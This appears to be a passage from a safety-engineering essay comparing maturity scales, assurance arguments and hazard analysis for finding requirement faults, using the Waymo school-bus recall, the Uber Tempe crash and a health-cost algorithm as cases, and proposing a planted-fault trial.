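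*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, contains Waymo's explanation of one cause. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. A car stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on to get out of the way.

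This rule had existed for some time without causing the problem. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the behaviour. Its recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and it finished updating its cars on 17 November. The update stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped.

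Both rules were reasonable, but the requirements lacked a rule for when they conflicted, so the conflict is a requirement fault. An error by the new prediction method may have triggered it in particular incidents, since a bus that is picking up children isn't trying to leave, and a perfect predictor would not conclude that a waiting car was blocking it. But even a perfect predictor might correctly detect that the car was blocking a different priority vehicle, such as a public bus behind it. Under the old priorities, the car could then have driven past the school bus.

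The violations continued after the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports 24 violations in the Austin school district since the start of the school year, including three in December and one on 12 January. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour test in early December, for which the district lent Waymo seven buses. Two or three more violations occurred after the test.

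NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading students and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

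This incident may reflect an incomplete requirement as well as the remote worker's wrong answer. The car had stopped, and it would presumably have stayed there if the worker had answered correctly. But somebody had decided that a single answer from a remote worker could release a car from a stop like this. A requirement for a second check, or for the car to wait until its own cameras showed the arms folding in, might have prevented the incident. A month earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car pass a stopped school bus.

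The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released these findings. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, noting that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Either the update failed to fix the original fault, or other faults caused the same behaviour. The January incident fits the second explanation better, because the car stopped, then drove on only after the worker answered.

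The standard that the cars should meet is also in dispute. Waymo told CBS News that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The Austin district issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, so 24 is small by comparison. An assistant police chief replied that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second.

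Neither comparison is conclusive, because neither accounts for how many stopped buses each group encountered. An individual driver may encounter few in a semester, while Waymo's cars encounter thousands a week across the country. If the requirement is to obey the law every time, each violation fails to meet it. If the requirement is to do better than human drivers, the cars might meet it while still passing buses illegally, and the threshold itself would be open to challenge.

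Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays.

### What each approach would have put in writing

A maturity assessment, an assurance argument and a hazard analysis would each have required someone at Uber, the health care developer or Waymo to write something down. We can work out roughly what, but only in hindsight. Anyone who knows how Herzberg died can choose the question that would have saved her, but a team working in 2017 would have had hundreds of questions and no way to know which mattered most.

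Two rules reduce this danger without removing it. An approach gets credit only if its usual questions lead to the fault, and only if people at the time could have found the answer. Because all three cases are known failures, they can't show how often each approach prevents accidents or raises false alarms.

| Case | Approach | What someone would have had to write | Would it have shown the fault? |
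|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Maturity scale | How formally the team had assessed its risks and tests | Not directly, but a low level could have delayed road tests |
| Tempe | Assurance argument | Why the car could safely wait a second and rely on the operator | Probably, if reviewers checked how operators behaved |
| Tempe | Hazard analysis | How the brake command could come too late | Probably |
| Health costs | Maturity scale | How accurate the model was for different groups | Not if the team measured accuracy in predicting cost |
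| Health costs | Assurance argument | Why predicted cost was a good measure of need | Only if a reviewer questioned whether equal need leads to equal spending |
| Health costs | Hazard analysis | How a very sick patient could get a low score | Probably, if analysts considered patients with poor access to care |
| School buses | Maturity scale | How the cars performed in tests with stopped buses | Only if the tests included a vehicle that the car seemed to block |
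| School buses | Assurance argument | Why the cars would stay stopped until the bus had finished | Perhaps not, because the conflicting rule belonged to a different part of the design |
| School buses | Hazard analysis | When it would be dangerous for a stopped car to move | Probably, if analysts repeated the work after the August release |

A maturity scale could have helped most in the Tempe crash, although none of its usual attributes concerns pedestrian behaviour. Fortune reports that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan, so it would have rated low on a scale that covers formal assessment and outside review. A manager could have used that rating as a reason to keep the cars off public roads, though no one would have learned from it that the software needed to keep Herzberg's past positions.

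The health care model shows that a sensible item on a scale, such as fairness, can falsely reassure a team. A team could have checked whether the model's predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients, found that they were, and recorded no gap. But the check would have used cost as the correct answer, repeating the mistake in the label.

An argument would have made that mistake easier for reviewers to find. Under AMLAS, engineers would have had to explain why they used cost, and they had a reasonable explanation, which is that sick people tend to cost more. A reviewer who knew about unequal access to care might have objected, but another might have approved the explanation, and the finished argument would then have made the choice look well supported. If the argument's top goal had been to find the patients who would cost the most, reviewers would have had nothing to object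 to.

The school bus fault could have been easier to miss in a safety argument. Suppose engineers had argued before August 2025 that the cars stayed stopped for school buses, with good test results as evidence. The rule about priority vehicles could have had its own branch of the diagram and its own evidence. When Waymo changed the prediction method, neither requirement changed, so comparing the old and new requirements would have revealed no difference. The engineers would have noticed a problem only if they had linked the test results to the old prediction method and repeated the tests with the new one.

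A search for defeaters might have connected the two branches, much as the CERN team used doubts to find connections between parts of its protection system. Someone could have written "unless another rule tells the car to move". That doubt is easy to think of now, but in 2025 it would have been one of many, and with a car that had always stayed stopped in tests, the team would have had little reason to pursue it.

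STPA seems well suited to all three cases. Analysts would ask what happens if a Waymo car gives the command to drive on while children are crossing. That question leads to possible causes, including a conflicting rule and a wrong answer from a remote worker. This apparent advantage may be partly hindsight, since STPA's questions are so general that almost any accident fits one of them. The analysts would still have had to think of the particular cause and decide it was worth a requirement.

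Uber's one-second delay also shows that a protection against one hazard can introduce a new fault. Uber added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently, but when the alarm was real, the delay used up most of the remaining time. Like the restart button in the warehouse, the delay needed its own hazard analysis.

Writing down the assumption that an operator would respond in time would not have been enough in Tempe. A reviewer could have accepted Uber's operating procedures as evidence for it, because they already required operators to watch the road, keep their hands near the wheel and take control in an emergency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which left nobody else to notice a distracted operator. Investigators later used video from the car's inward-facing camera to see where the operator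 had been looking. Uber could have used such recordings before the crash to find out how often its operators looked away.

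## Evidence on which approach finds more requirement faults

Past failures such as the Tempe crash can suggest which questions would have exposed a fault, but not how often teams ask those questions in time. The claim that arguments expose wrong requirements more reliably than scores do is about frequency. To test it, researchers would have to decide what to count, apply both approaches to requirements with the same faults, and compare the counts.

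### What "more reliably" could mean

The most obvious measure is the detection rate, the share of real requirement faults that a team finds. Researchers also need the false alarm rate, the share of reported problems that turn out not to be faults. False alarms take time to dismiss, and engineers who receive too many may stop reading the reports. The time a team spends looking for faults matters too, because it could spend those hours on other safety work.

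Suppose the documents for the warehouse detector contain ten requirement faults, and two teams review them.

| | Team that writes an argument | Team that assigns a score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 12 | 5 |
| Real faults among them | 6 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 50% | 20% |
| Hours of work | 36 | 12 |
| Hours per real fault | 6 | 3 |

The team with the argument found more faults, but the team with the scale spent half as much effort per fault found, raised fewer false alarms, and has 24 hours left to measure how fast people move in the bay. Detection rates alone would not show this trade-off.

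"Reliably" also suggests that the result should not depend on which team does the work. Researchers can measure agreement by dividing the number of faults both teams found by the number found by at least one team. Suppose two teams each find six of the ten faults. If they find the same six, their agreement is 1 and the second team has added nothing. If they have only two in common, their agreement is 0.2, but together they have found all ten. Low agreement is therefore a problem for a manager who can pay for only one team, but it makes a second team more useful.

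A simple count gives every fault equal weight, however serious it is. A team that finds nine minor faults but misses a tenth, dangerous one involving scooters has a detection rate of 90%, so researchers should also report the results for the most dangerous faults separately.

They also need a rule for what counts as finding a fault. A scoring team might learn about the scooters in a discussion but leave the maturity level unchanged. The discovery should still count if someone records the problem where the engineers will see it, since the aim is to correct the requirement. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues warn in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that fallacies can undermine a safety case's claims. However, a reviewer who finds a fallacy has found a fault in the argument, but not necessarily in the requirement.

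### What researchers have compared so far

As of October 2026, no published trial seems to have compared a maturity scale with an assurance argument on detection, false alarms, agreement or cost. The nearest comparison is between arguments and prescriptive standards, which list the activities developers must carry out.

In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and colleagues applied both assurance cases and a prescriptive standard to the software of an aircraft's wheel brakes. They concluded that the approaches complement each other, because developers can use an assurance case to explain why the evidence a standard requires supports a safety claim. They reasoned from one example and did not run an experiment in which separate teams looked for faults. A prescriptive standard also differs from a maturity scale, although developers can satisfy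 either by producing the listed evidence.

Researchers don't know much about how well the standards themselves work. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by Graydon and Holloway, reports on a 2014 workshop about this question. Aviation's good safety record, which people often cite in defense of standards, may not show that they work. Careful developers might build safe software with or without a standard, and several participants thought the best teams would. Serious accidents may also be too rare for a meaningful comparison. The same objections would apply to a company that cited the good record of its highly rated models, or of its products with safety cases.

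Graydon and Holloway also distinguish correct software from safe software. Most of the standards they discuss are better suited to showing that software meets its requirements than to showing that those requirements are safe. A researcher who counted all defects together could therefore conclude that an approach worked well even if it caught coding mistakes but missed every requirement fault.

They discuss three kinds of study that could provide better evidence. The table applies them to maturity scales and assurance arguments.

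| Study | What researchers could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Records of defects and accidents | Whether projects with higher maturity levels later prove to have fewer requirement faults | Companies keep records private, and careful teams may earn higher levels anyway |
| Survey of assessors | Whether assessors interpret the same item in the same way | People's opinions about detection may be wrong |
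| Experiment with planted defects | Whether one approach leads teams to find more faults | Professionals are hard to recruit, and small examples may not resemble real systems |

The study of records resembles McDermid's proposal at the workshop to find out whether standards work better at the higher levels of rigour they demand for more dangerous systems. A company could do the same for a maturity scale, using its own files. If models at level 3 had as many requirement faults as models at level 1, the company would have good reason to doubt that the levels helped with such faults.

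### How much is known about arguments

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak. They found little serious research on whether a safety case is a better use of money and effort than other safety work. The main study they discuss, by Rinehart and colleagues, drew on published papers and on interviews with people about their own practice. One claim in that study is that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. If so, their arguments might well expose more missing requirements, but the claim is too broad to test as it stands.

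Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, whose researchers developed AMLAS, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They also point out that weak evidence does not mean safety cases are useless, and that the evidence for most other safety activities is weak too.

A proposed study of aircraft software would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the records that developers produce under DO-178C. Researchers would use interviews and observation to judge how well engineers understood the software's contribution to hazards, then count the safety events that the software caused over five years.

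They suggest that the result could depend on the system. A clearer and more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but reduce safety events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, arguments could be especially useful for learned components, whose behaviour is often new and hard to specify. But this is a hypothesis, and the proposed study does not include a maturity scale.

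Practitioners' accounts are more favourable. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, researchers invited 45 people, interviewed the nine who agreed, and asked them to rate the benefits of assurance cases from 1 to 5. Better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety both averaged 3.86. One safety specialist said that writing an argument prompts the question, "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" A warehouse engineer who asked this about the assumed walking speed could discover that people also ride scooters there.

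Only three of the nine mentioned this benefit in their interviews, and people who agree to discuss assurance cases may like them more than most people do. The published averages are possible with seven answers but not with eight or nine, so two participants probably did not rate the benefits. In the participants' experience, writing an argument can reveal wrong safety requirements, but such requirements are also one reason it is hard to gather accurate information for the argument.

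Stronger evidence that people can find real problems by challenging an argument comes from the about 25 problems that one of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees recalled and the ten unaddressed doubts in the CERN study. However, no second team applied a maturity scale to the same system in either case. The hazard analysis experiments did compare teams, but those teams used different methods and did not write arguments or assign scores.

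### Whether the format matters

If teams that write arguments do find more faults, the cause could be the argument's format or the work that goes into it. A few researchers have studied the format separately.

The early developers of safety arguments drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described the parts of everyday arguments. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* describes an experiment in which people evaluated and communicated the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each. Using Toulmin's structure helped them with only one of the articles, and they generally found the structures hard to produce. The experiment was about tools for information analysts, not safety engineers, but it suggests that a format's benefit can vary with the document, so one or two examples are not enough to judge assurance arguments.

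*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure. The experiment is relevant to requirement faults only if people notice more of them in one structure than in another.

A more rigorous notation could make some faults harder to find. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that translating arguments into formal logic is worthwhile, partly because fewer people might be able to read them. For example, a night-shift worker could dispute the sentence "everyone in the bay walks" but might not understand it as a formula.

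Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that changing the process would improve safety cases more than inventing new notations. He wants engineers to look for ways a system may be unsafe, and to stop treating the safety case as paperwork to complete after design. If he is right, the number of requirement faults a team finds could depend more on how it uses a notation than on whether it writes arguments or assigns scores.

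In some methods, an analyst assigns a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence in an argument, and an algorithm combines these values into a confidence level for the top claim. Comparing this level with a maturity score would not show which approach finds more requirement faults, because the level measures how far to trust the argument rather than how many faults were found. Diemert and colleagues also report that Graydon and Holloway had little success reproducing the published examples of several such methods, and that some of the results were implausible.

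### A trial that could settle the matter

Researchers could plant requirement faults in realistic dossiers and count how many each team finds. Graydon and Holloway mention similar experiments on code inspection, in which participants look for defects that researchers planted in a program.

A dossier for the warehouse detector might contain the list of hazards, the requirements, the labelling instructions, the test results and some site records. It would include faults of all five kinds, from the 2 m line to the missing limit on false alarms, and a careful team must be able to discover each one. To make the scooters discoverable, the researchers could put a delivery note among the site records, or provide a site contact who describes the night shift only if asked. Other dossiers should have correct requirements, to measure how often teams report faults that don't exist.

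The researchers would then randomly assign teams to four groups. Two groups would start with the same completed hazard analysis, and two without one. The table shows two sets of detection rates that such a trial could produce.

| Group | Possible result A | Possible result B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 40% | 40% |
| Argue | 60% | 60% |
| Score, with the hazard analysis | 65% | 60% |
| Argue, with the same hazard analysis | 65% | 80% |

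In both results, when teams have no hazard analysis, writing an argument does 20 percentage points better than scoring a maturity assessment. In result A, this advantage disappears when both groups have the same hazard analysis, so writing an argument probably helped because it led teams to look for hazards. If so, a company could get the same benefit by adding a hazard analysis to its maturity assessment. In result B, writing an argument is 20 points better with or without a hazard analysis, so it contributes something that the hazard analysis does not.

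The hazard analysis must not reveal the planted faults. It could state that a late stop is dangerous and leave the teams to work out that scooters make the stop too late. If the planted fault is a hazard that nobody identified, the analysis must omit that hazard.

The choice of scale or argument pattern could decide the result in advance. A fair trial would use a scale that has an item for requirements, which the original PCMM lacks. It would also use an argument pattern in which teams must support the claim that the system's requirements are correct, which AMLAS does not require. Every team should get the same time and comparable training.

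The judges of the reports should not know which approach a team used, because they may favour one. An assistant could rewrite each report as a plain list of suspected faults before the judges see it. The judges will also find real faults that nobody planted, and should not count these as false alarms.

The size of the trial depends on the difference that researchers want to detect. A standard formula for comparing two rates is:

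n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent faults that each group must review, and p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. The value 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For detection rates of 60% and 40%, n is about 95. For 55% and 45%, it is about 390, so a small trial could easily miss a modest advantage.

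These numbers assume that a different team reviews each fault. In practice each team would review several, and a strong team would tend to find most of them, so ten results from one team provide less information than ten from ten teams. Researchers allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of faults per team and ρ is the correlation between results from the same team. The next table uses detection rates of 60% and 40% and ten faults per team.

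| Correlation within a team | Fault reviews per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 181 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 352 | 36 |

The faults also need to vary. If every team looked for the same ten faults, the trial could show which approach was better at finding those ten, but the result might not hold for other faults. The researchers would need many dossiers, preferably from different industries.

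With a correlation of 0.1, the four groups would need 76 teams in total. If each team had three people and worked for two days, the trial would take 456 person-days, about five times as many as the CERN argument took. That is expensive, but cheap compared with developing an automated car.

Recruiting 228 suitable people might be harder than paying them. Graydon and Holloway note that students are easier to recruit than professionals but may not perform like them. They suggest that companies, which already let employees review technical papers, also let them take part in experiments. Even then, volunteers would not have time to write a full-scale safety argument, so a two-day trial would test only small ones.

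Good material is also scarce. When Gohar and colleagues searched for safety arguments with recorded doubts, they often found papers that contained only part of an argument and no doubts. Researchers would probably need confidential company documents to make their dossiers realistic.

Habli and colleagues think managers are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice on a real project. They consider it more practical to run case studies, in which researchers observe one approach in its normal setting. An observer could see what prompted an engineer to question the 2 m line, such as a box in a diagram or a remark from a colleague, but not whether the same engineer would have questioned it while filling in a maturity scale.

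### Estimating what both teams missed

On a real project, nobody has a list of planted faults, so researchers cannot calculate a detection rate directly. They can estimate the total number of hazards or faults from the overlap between two teams that work separately. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, by catching and marking some animals and later counting how many marked ones they catch again. The formula is:

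N = a × b / s

Here a and b are the numbers of hazards the two teams found, s is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40 hazards, or half. If it was just as good at finding the hazards the first team missed, it found half of all the hazards. It found 30, so the total should be about 60. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, which suggests that about ten hazards are on neither list.

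Even if the method's assumptions hold, random variation means the true total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70. A larger problem is that both teams may miss the same hazards. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. Each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, so each lists 50. Their lists share 32 easy hazards and two hard ones, and the formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Together the teams found 66 hazards and missed 34, but the estimate implies that they missed only about eight.

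The estimate is too low because the overlap consists mostly of easy hazards, which makes each team seem better at finding hazards than it is. If both teams believe that everyone in the bay walks, neither will list the scooters, and the scooters will not affect the estimate. Two teams that follow the same argument pattern may also accept the same standard assumption, and two teams that use the same maturity scale may overlook whatever it leaves out. Their close agreement could look like evidence that they had found almost everything.

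Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the teams describe the same hazard in different words and researchers recognise only 10 of the 20 matches, the estimated total rises from 60 to 120. It can also be too high if one team concentrates on sensors and the other on people, because their lists will overlap very little. The formula does not suit the CERN figures either, because the experts and the team did not work separately.

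A trial with planted faults would show how wrong the overlap estimate can be, because researchers could compare it with the number they planted. If pairs of engineering teams regularly missed four times as many faults as the formula suggested, a company would know to distrust a low estimate on its own projects. The company could reduce the error by choosing reviewers with different backgrounds, because a third team of engineers might miss the same faults, while someone from the night shift would already know about the scooters.
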